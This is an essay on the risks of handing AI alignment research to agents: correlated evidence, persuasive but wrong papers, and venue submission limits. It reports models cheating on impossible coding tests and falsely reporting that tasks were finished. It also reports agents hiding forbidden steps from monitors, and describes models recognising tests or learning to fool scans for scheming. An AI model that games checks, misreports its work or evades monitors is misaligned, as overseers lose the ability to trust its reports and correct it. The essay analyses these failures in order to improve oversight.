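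A good assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If developers approve a hundred agents, each assessed as having a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be a schemer. A mistake at any point can compromise every later assessment, because a scheming agent would help assess its own successor. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of approving a schemer, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is about 18%.

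The plan could also fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next system. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. If nobody finds a solution, the developers at least know that they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about developers who fail but think they have succeeded.

A large body of research could make an unsafe system look safe if individual papers contain mistakes that nobody notices. For example, an agent might question a model about its past actions, check the answers against a log and conclude that the model is honest. But the model may be honest only about things that someone can look up. Even if every paper is correct, the system could still look safe if someone combines related evidence as though it were independent. Checking each paper more carefully helps with the first problem but not the second.

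### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes could be harder to find. The first is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's first 100 papers contain 50 mistakes that reviewers catch and 10 that they miss. After training on the reviewers' feedback, the agent's next 100 papers might contain only 2 of the first kind but still 10 of the second. These papers are much better, but a reviewer who finds only two mistakes in them will probably trust later papers too much.

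Some evidence suggests that models already try to look successful when they are not. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. Both models date from April 2026 and have since been replaced. Researchers could catch this behavior because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would find it much harder to catch an agent that falsely reported ruling out scheming.

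Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no person would make them. For example, models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people overlook, so a model under test might recognise another model's writing in the files and realise that it is being tested, even if the file names don't reveal this.

People may also be unable to follow the argument at all, though this is more of a worry for future systems than for the papers agents write today. A very capable agent could rely on concepts that have no human equivalent, or on patterns it has learned from vast amounts of data and can't explain. In that case, more time wouldn't help a reviewer find a mistake.

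The agents' work is also likely to be more correlated than people's, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even different models can learn the same biases if developers train them against the same automated scorer.

The fifth reason is volume. More papers contain more mistakes in total, and reviewers who have to read them quickly are more likely to accept a machine's output uncritically, which psychologists call automation bias. Evidence from more papers is also harder to combine, because any two papers might share a hidden weakness. Ten papers form 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 papers form 499,500.

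Checking every pair of papers still wouldn't be enough, because a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third.

Reviewers with too many papers to read could have an agent pick out the few that matter most, but their conclusions would then depend on which papers it picked. Suppose 30 papers test a scheming model and 20 of them find signs of scheming. A summary based on the other ten would make the model look safe. Even an agent that isn't hostile might write that summary if it learned in training that reviewers like clear, reassuring conclusions.

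A large body of research can also repeat a single mistake many times. So far, people have invented most of the measures that agents try to improve, but agents will probably start to invent their own. Suppose an agent invents a "candour score" that rewards a model for admitting small errors but doesn't test whether it admits large ones. If 400 later projects use the score, they will all have the same flaw.

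### Ten papers that find nothing

Suppose ten papers each look for scheming in a new model and find none. If the model is safe, each paper is certain to find nothing. If it is scheming, each has a one-third chance of finding nothing. The company starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8. If the papers are independent, Bayes' rule gives new odds of:

(0.2 / 0.8) × (1/3)¹⁰

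That is a probability of about 4 in a million, and most people would be happy to release a model on that basis.

But the papers may all rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has absorbed from its data. Suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers will find nothing whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that a scheming model gets through all ten is then:

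0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰

This is almost exactly 10%, and it puts the probability of scheming at about 2.4%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. Every paper could be free of errors, because the only mistake is in how someone combined them.

| Papers that find nothing | Chance of scheming, independent papers | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
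| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 2.4% |

When the papers share the assumption, those after the fifth add almost nothing. A single study that cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk to about 0.25%, which no number of further papers of the same kind could do. The ten clean results slightly raise that chance, from 10% to about 12%, because tests that don't work always come back clean.

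These figures depend heavily on the 10%, which someone has to estimate. They also assume the tests are useless if the assumption is false. If each paper still had an independent one-in-five chance of detecting a schemer, ten clean papers would bring the risk down to about 0.3%, and fifty would make it negligible. So a large number of papers can make up for weak tests, as long as each test has some independent chance of detecting a schemer.

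Real evidence would be much messier. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability technique. Others come from biases that the reviewers share, or from a way of thinking that the whole field takes for granted. The connections can also change suddenly. If hundreds of papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and a new model learns how, all of those papers become unreliable at once. A calculation that treated them as independent would still show hardly any risk.

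### Slop that persuades

John Wentworth raised a similar worry in early 2025, before agents could carry out whole research projects. He argued that bad AI-generated alignment work was more likely than scheming to cause disaster. In his scenario, a company adopts a solution that doesn't work, has its AI systems improve themselves further, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski found this plausible, partly from using language models for mathematical research. The models produced proofs that looked right but assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer models' proofs were more convincing, so Demski took longer to find the flaws. Demski concluded that models were becoming persuasive faster than they were becoming truthful.

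This complaint is now largely out of date in mathematics wherever Lean can check the proof. Demski had mentioned machine-checked proofs as a fallback, but safety arguments still have no equivalent.

Demski also describes a software developer who tried an AI tool that builds whole applications. After a few simple examples, the developer said it was like magic, but became less impressed with each hour and eventually decided that the tool worked best on the examples people try first. Demski expects better tools to impress people for days, then weeks, and eventually months or years before anyone notices the problem. By then, a company might have built several generations of AI on a safety method that works only in the cases its researchers tried.

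One objection is that AI systems that produce slop are weak. If their safety ideas sound good but don't work, their ideas for building stronger AI should fail too, so no dangerous system would result. Demski replied that people can quickly test whether an idea makes a system more capable and throw out the many that fail, but long-term effects are much harder to test. The same system could therefore be very good at work with quick feedback and bad at predicting what happens years later.

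The same critic thought it hardly mattered whether the AI produced persuasive nonsense or admitted that it didn't know, because companies might go ahead anyway and some people had convinced themselves, without any help from AI, that alignment was solved. Demski conceded that the argument depends on companies taking an honest "I don't know" seriously, and that better research assistants won't help if they don't. If they do, a persuasive assistant could remove their last reason to wait, while one that reports failure could delay a dangerous release.

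Demski predicted that good ideas would be overlooked among the mediocre ones. Another commenter doubted this, because someone with a much better method should be able to show impressive results with little computing power. That seems right for a method that improves a measurable score. But a correct argument that the standard safety test is misleading might produce no impressive result, and it would have to compete with thousands of papers that use the test.

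In a 2026 comment, Wei Dai separates two problems with handing alignment research to AI. Some systems care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding, while others try hard but aren't good enough and make innocent mistakes. Dai suspects that the innocent mistakes may be more dangerous, because people can already see models cutting corners on ordinary tasks. If developers fixed the corner-cutting, the systems would seem trustworthy while still producing wrong solutions that look right both to people and to the systems themselves. Making agents more honest might therefore increase people's trust in them more than it improves their work.

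### Are people any better?

Human researchers share errors too, as physicists did when they believed in the ether. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, doesn't think individual scientists have great judgement either. He thinks science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the field would lose much of that protection.

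How much it would lose is unclear, because human alignment researchers aren't very independent either. Many read the same papers and work for the same few companies. One reply to Pfau was that people will keep checking the important results for some time, and can tell the models to avoid recurring mistakes. But this works only for mistakes that people can recognise.

The same reply also played down the many small judgements in a research project, arguing that most don't matter much. Pfau worries that nobody can check them all, because they are everywhere, from how an agent structures its code to which patterns it thinks are worth reporting. Both points can be true. Whether to plot a model's average honesty or its worst answers is a small decision, but plotting the average could hide a single answer bad enough that the model should not have been released.

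More varied evidence would help a lot. If five of the ten papers rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk of scheming falls from 2.4% to about 0.3%. But a 5% chance of a deeper flaw that makes all ten tests useless, such as the model recognising every test, would raise the risk back to about 1.5%. Using models from different companies may not remove such a flaw, since Mueller found that the mistakes of AI reviewers from different families were much more alike than people's mistakes were.

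Varied searches are also more likely to find a reproducible case of scheming, which would outweigh any number of papers that found none. A flood of truly different searches could therefore make an assessment much safer, if a positive result stops the release.

Held-out tests are another defence. The methods that Anthropic's agents found also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which is good evidence that agents do more than produce work that looks good. But a new sycophancy benchmark mainly tests whether a method works on more sycophancy questions. Nobody can safely test the case that matters most, in which a powerful model has a real chance to take control.

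Carlsmith replies that evidence can support predictions about situations nobody has tested. If you know Bob well, you can be confident before handing him a butcher's knife that he won't stab you with it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only a direct test counts. But people have a lot of experience with other people and knives, and almost none with AI systems that could take over. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligent system could fake good behaviour or disguise its internal activity, but thinks experiments on weaker systems can help researchers prepare for this.

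Fixing whatever a test detects can also be dangerous. If a scan shows that a model is lying and the developers keep changing the model until the scan no longer detects it, they may only have taught the model to lie in a way the scan misses. Carlsmith agrees that this is a problem but doesn't think it always happens. Training a model directly against the scan is different from using the scan only to check the finished model. But when thousands of agents are trying out fixes, even occasional checks can end up selecting for fixes that fool the scan. If 1,000 fixes all fail to stop the lying, and the scan misses a lying model 1% of the time, about ten will appear to work.

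Developers could also try to train agents to weigh evidence better. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human feedback will be enough, because people's approval is unreliable on these tasks. An agent could instead practise on something easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn to design good ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn little about it. Debate can reduce a chain of reasoning to one disputed step, but an overall safety assessment isn't a simple chain, so someone still has to combine many uncertain and related judgements.

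A commenter on Griffin's note about unsafe feedback suggested letting a different expert vouch for each part of the argument, with a mathematician checking the proofs and engineers checking the code, but wouldn't "bet the world on it". Each expert could be right about one part without anyone noticing that two parts rely on the same doubtful assumption.

### Would the same problem slow work on capabilities?

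If agents are bad at fuzzy research, they should also struggle to make AI more capable. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly on general questions about AI, so the weakness isn't limited to alignment. If it slowed alignment and capabilities research equally, people would have more time to fix it before much more powerful systems arrived, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to do so.

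In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin explains why the slowdown might not affect alignment and capabilities equally. A document about company culture is hard to judge, but its effects should eventually show up in profits, and a good idea for training AI should eventually improve a benchmark score. To train an AI system to make money, a developer could start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one, and finally reward the system for increasing a company's value by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a careless company could survive several failures.

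Alignment may have no such series of steps, because the most direct tests are the unsafe ones. Griffin compares choosing between safe and informative tests to testing a drug. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not show what the drug does to a person, and finding out by giving it to a patient may kill them. Approval from human reviewers is a safe signal, but agents could learn to win it without solving the problem.

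A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a broader version of this argument. Even if individual pieces of capabilities research are hard to judge, developers can eventually judge progress by revenue, and later by the world's output of chips and electricity. For alignment, they have only human judgement, which may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to build a stronger model, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align one. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate however hard people work on automating alignment, and that society would then need laws or norms to slow capabilities research down. Carlsmith broadly agreed.

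Another commenter doubts that commercial pressure will teach companies to evaluate difficult work. Suppose the owner of an AI system gives it $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the money, has lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing for a year, and only then gives the reward. If the system can plan that far ahead, the owner doesn't need to understand its business strategy. Companies could automate much of the economy this way without getting better at judging alignment research.

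The best reason for optimism in this exchange is that AI has improved in fairly small steps, with models closer together in both time and ability. Evidence about today's model should then be more relevant to its successor. But smaller steps also require more assessments. If developers halve the size of each step and the risk of wrongly approving a schemer falls from 2% to 1% per assessment, they need twenty assessments instead of ten, and the total risk is still about 18%. Smaller steps reduce the total only if halving the step more than halves the risk per assessment, which could happen if most mistakes come from abilities that appear suddenly. Smaller steps would help much less if the mistakes come from an assumption that every assessment shares.

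## Which arrangements could turn volume into progress?

In October 2026, arXiv, the main website where computer scientists, mathematicians and physicists share papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. That month it received more papers than ever. Such limits only change how many papers reach readers. Other arrangements are meant to improve how people judge papers or to make papers easier to check. These look more promising, although the evidence for most of them is thin.

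### Limiting submissions

arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which relies on volunteers. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a fairly small share of authors for sending in many low-quality papers. Moderators spend so much time on these that good papers can wait for days or weeks.

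Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions reached 42,152 in October, up about 4% on September. They might have risen more without the limit, so the increase doesn't prove that the limit failed. But a limit per person can't do much about growth in the number of people submitting. Someone running the automated assistant Liz Lemma around the clock would produce about 70,000 papers a year and could now post only 24, but three thousand people with similar assistants could still post 72,000 a year between them.

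The limit is also easy to avoid. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) argues that an operation that mass-produces papers can do the same, while a student posting thesis chapters has to wait. Rejected papers also count towards the limit.

Authors who can send only two papers will probably leave out their trivial ones. But a persuasive but wrong paper may look like an author's best work, so the author is likely to send it.

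The journal TMLR, where single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year, has adopted a more elaborate quota. It comes from a family of rules that Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, designed to treat teams fairly. Each researcher has an annual budget, and every author of a paper has to spend part of theirs to submit it. At TMLR the budget is 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them:

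1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

TMLR wanted someone who always writes with eight other people to be able to submit nine papers a year, which makes p about 0.54.

| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers each author can submit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A simple cap treats a one-author paper and a nine-author paper the same, and a senior researcher who reaches the cap can block junior colleagues from submitting. But if the amount a paper counts against each author's quota falls too quickly as authors are added, people gain by adding names. Shah uses a model in which the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit. In that model, TMLR's quota lets a researcher earn 2 units of credit from two solo papers, or about 3.2 from leading nine papers padded to nine authors each. Setting the quota's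 parameter p to 1 would remove this advantage, but each member of a nine-person team could then submit only five papers a year.

Padding author lists doesn't let a fixed group submit more papers in total. Nine people who put all their names on nine papers have used up submission budgets that would have covered 18 solo papers. The risk comes from people who would never have submitted anything themselves but are willing to be listed as authors.

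The quota roughly matches the supply of reviewers. By default, TMLR assigns each reviewer no more than six papers a year. If every paper needs three reviews, one reviewer can cover two papers, which is also the limit for a solo author. However, TMLR doubles that limit for its own reviewers, so a reviewer who submitted four solo papers would need twelve reviews and do at most six by default. It is too early to say whether the quota has improved the journal's reviewing.

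A submission limit can also depend on the quality of an author's earlier papers. JPART, a public administration journal, allows each author three submissions a year, but only two if its editors reject the first two without review. This rule targets visibly bad work and has little effect on careful authors.

How a venue enforces its limit on papers per author also matters. Suppose two authors are each one paper over the limit and wrote one paper together. Rejecting that paper brings both within the limit, while rejecting a different paper from each removes one more than necessary. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) tested this on 11 years of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that choosing more carefully which papers to reject could avoid up to 19% of the rejections made to enforce such limits.

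For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which can lack an author qualified to review. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, so the first limit will remove very few. The second should matter more, because about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had authors who submitted several such papers. But established researchers could help newcomers get around it by lending their names, which ICLR acknowledges and is watching for. Even with these limits, ICLR received about 60,000 papers, according to an unofficial count.

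### Making authors answer for their papers

At most conferences, only accepted papers become public under their authors' names. ICLR also reveals who wrote rejected papers once reviewing is over, and the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop have suggested that other venues do the same. This might deter people who are willing to waste a reviewer's time but don't want to look foolish in public. When the chairs asked for permission to publish the most AI-sounding abstracts as examples, nearly all the submitters refused.

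But ICLR has always had this policy, and its submissions still rose by 68% in 2026. Someone who wants one publication for a job application before leaving the field has little reputation to lose. The policy may also discourage a newcomer with an odd but good idea, since reviewers often reject good papers. And it does nothing to stop a persuasive but wrong paper whose author believes it.

Invented references are a more objective basis for penalties. The workshop's chairs treated the worst cases as grounds for early rejection, and arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers.

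That standard protects honest authors, but careless ones can meet it by having another agent check the bibliography, without improving the research. The ban therefore catches only the sloppiest of the visibly wrong papers. Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, also quotes the view that in computer science, having a paper on arXiv can itself bring status. If so, people have a reason to post weak papers even when no journal would take them.

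One commenter on the workshop's figures proposed separate venues for safety research that relies heavily on AI. Reviewers elsewhere would have less to read, and authors could share such work without disguising how they produced it. But authors would have to admit how much they used AI, and those seeking prestige would prefer the main venues. The new venues would also receive all four kinds of mediocre research, and readers might ignore them as they already ignore most unknown authors.

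A separate venue would be more useful if it set its own entry requirements, such as code that another agent can run. OpenAI's mathematics release came close to this, since nobody had to review the papers for a journal and many came with Lean code.

### Checking the work before anyone reads it

Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which agents reduced ten measurable faults, did much of the filtering before a person read anything. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the procedure for each method:

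1. The agent writes a short paper with no results, covering its motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects the method if the agent has used test data, copied answers from itself or another leading model, or used a larger model to generate data.
3. Another monitor compares the paper with the code, and rejects the method if they differ or if the paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce it.
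4. The paper stays frozen while the agent trains and tests the model, and any change to the code needs new approval.

This is similar to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data. An agent that set out to reduce flattery and happened to reduce something else can't claim in its paper that it had planned to do so. Whoever runs the agents has to do some extra work, but it is small compared with the work of having people read 1,500 undocumented methods.

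The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% of them, or about 38, for cheating. In most of these runs, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, built training data to imitate a test, or hidden a forbidden step. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, and the code monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots.

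Checking that a paper matches its code also won't reveal a badly designed experiment. The sabotage monitor that had only learned one model's way of naming variables would pass, because its code would do what the paper described.

A held-out test could catch this mistake, but only if its builders had included sabotage by a different model. Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing, a team that tries 20 of them has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. The Anthropic researchers used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed the separate Petri audits as a final test. People still have to build all these tests, and a trivial variation on a method that already works will pass them.

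Independent replication is cheap for short experiments. At $4 an hour for an agent, repeating the ten best methods for a fault would cost $80 if each took two hours, plus the cost of computing power for training. The check would be stronger if the agent repeating the work saw only the written method and had to write its own code.

Replication by a second agent would expose bugs and lucky results, but not mistakes that both agents make. When Arcadia Impact repeated its projects, the new agents ran into the same failures as the old ones. If 200 papers out of 1,000 were wrong, half because of bugs and half because of a flaw in the method as written, a faithful replication would catch only the 100 with bugs, and readers would trust the 100 with flawed methods more.

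Logs of failed attempts help readers judge how much of a winning method's success was luck. In the earlier example of 150 methods with noisy scores, more than a third of the winner's apparent lead was luck, and readers can correct for that only if they know about the other 149. A full log also makes it harder to cite ten clean tests of a model and leave out twenty that found scheming. Anthropic's agents posted each result and its code to a shared forum, so keeping the record took almost no extra work.

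Limits on submissions work against this kind of openness. People who can post only two papers a month won't use one to report a failure. Avasthi thinks preprint servers should welcome dead ends and null results, and should process papers faster if they link to their data, code and version history. Such records may be hard to fake in laboratory science. But an agent that runs a pointless experiment on a chatbot also produces real code and data, so the records wouldn't help readers avoid trivial work. Failed attempts probably belong in a database that agents can search, where nobody has to read them one by one.

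### Condensing a thousand papers into five

Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification" to reduce the amount people have to read. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. These could include new experiments, so compactification is more ambitious than summarising.

A second agent would score the result by reading only the new papers and trying to predict the conclusions of the original ones. Suppose an agent condenses 1,000 papers on flattery into five. If the second agent can predict 60% of the original conclusions before reading the five and 90% after, the new papers contain much of the original findings. Developers could train agents to raise this score. At two hours a paper, a person could check the five in about a day, while the full thousand would take about a year.

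Bowkis and colleagues prefer compactification to having an agent pick out the most important papers, which would require people to trust its choice. With compactification, an agent that leaves out a major finding should lose points. Fewer papers also make it easier to work out which ones rely on the same assumption. The approach should work particularly well on duplicates, since fifty papers that report the same result can become one.

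But a high score would mean only that the new papers agree with the old ones. If all 1,000 papers use the same faulty measure of honesty, the best compactification will reproduce their mistaken conclusions. A careful reader might find the fault more easily in five papers than in a thousand, but the agent wouldn't score higher for pointing it out.

The score could also undervalue the most important result. Suppose 990 papers conclude that a monitor works and ten describe a way around it. Five papers that left out the workaround would still allow 99% accuracy. Trivial work would distort the score too. If 400 of the papers were about punctuation, the agent would score higher by covering punctuation. Someone would have to decide how much each conclusion matters, which brings back some of the judgement compactification was meant to avoid.

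People would also have to trust the agent that makes the predictions. It might learn more from a dense list of numbers than from a clear argument, and training would then favour papers that people can't follow. Compactification is only a suggestion for future research, so it would need to be tested. One simple test would be to plant a serious error in a collection of papers and see whether people find it more often after reading the condensed version.

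### Improving the judges

In TASTE, discussing proposals in pairs mainly helped identify the preferences other researchers were likely to share. Discussion might therefore be useful for deciding which proposals deserve an experiment, but it is too expensive for sorting a flood of them. Even before any discussion, each proposal took four researchers about six minutes each. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in its August study, that comes to $60 per proposal, or $600,000 for 10,000.

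More elaborate discussion may not help much either. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues think structured methods like this probably won't be enough for the hardest alignment questions, because the experts' own judgement is limited. If the experts all accept the same persuasive error, discussing it may only make them more confident.

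AI triage costs far less per paper than human review, and whoever runs the filter can charge the paper's producer for it. Models are good enough to help remove obviously wrong papers, but in Hamroun's test even the best one missed about 40% of the serious flaws planted in articles. Researchers who write unusual papers have the most to lose, and they may never find out that no person read their work.

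One safeguard is for people to read a random sample of the papers that the models reject. They would notice if the filter were generally poor, but probably not if it missed only a few exceptional papers. If a model rejects 9,000 papers, nine of which are excellent, someone who reads 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding an excellent one.

Planting flawed and excellent papers would give a better answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error each review process tends to miss. Organisers could also plant excellent papers that appeared after the reviewing model's training data ends, so that the model couldn't remember how important they turned out to be. Both tests cover only errors and breakthroughs that people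 already recognise.

### Who pays for the filtering?

Whether a flood does harm depends a lot on where the papers go. Suppose an agent writes 50 papers at $100 each, one of them is good, and it costs $1,000 to check each paper. A laboratory that keeps the papers to itself pays $5,000 to produce them and $50,000 to find the good one. If it publishes all 50 unchecked, it pays only the $5,000, but ten research groups that each check all of them will spend $500,000 between them.

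A laboratory that has to filter its own agents' papers has an incentive to make checking easier and to stop the agents when their papers aren't worth reading. Anthropic's agents produced about 150 methods for each fault, but outsiders had only a few write-ups to read. Someone who sends unchecked papers to arXiv lacks that incentive, because volunteers do the checking.

Public venues can shift some of the cost back to submitters. Shah mentions an AI conference that charges $100 per submission in 2026 but waives the fee if none of the authors has another submission. The fee would cover only a tenth of the $1,000 check, and it would be negligible for a company that can afford thousands of agent-hours. TMLR and similar venues ask submitters to review in return, and reviewing is harder to buy.

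If a laboratory keeps the output private, other laboratories may repeat the same failures, and outsiders can't catch mistakes that it missed. Private filtering also depends on what the laboratory wants to find. A team looking for a method that reduces flattery wants one that works, so its interests mostly match everyone else's. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to keep the reassuring papers and ignore the rest.

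For new methods, it therefore makes sense for a laboratory to run thousands of attempts privately, test the best ones, and publish a few papers with the code and a searchable log. Evidence about whether a model is safe to release needs stricter treatment. Outside reviewers should be able to see every test the company ran, including those left out of its summary, and to run some of their own. Since they couldn't read all of it, they, rather than the company, should be able to choose which parts to check.
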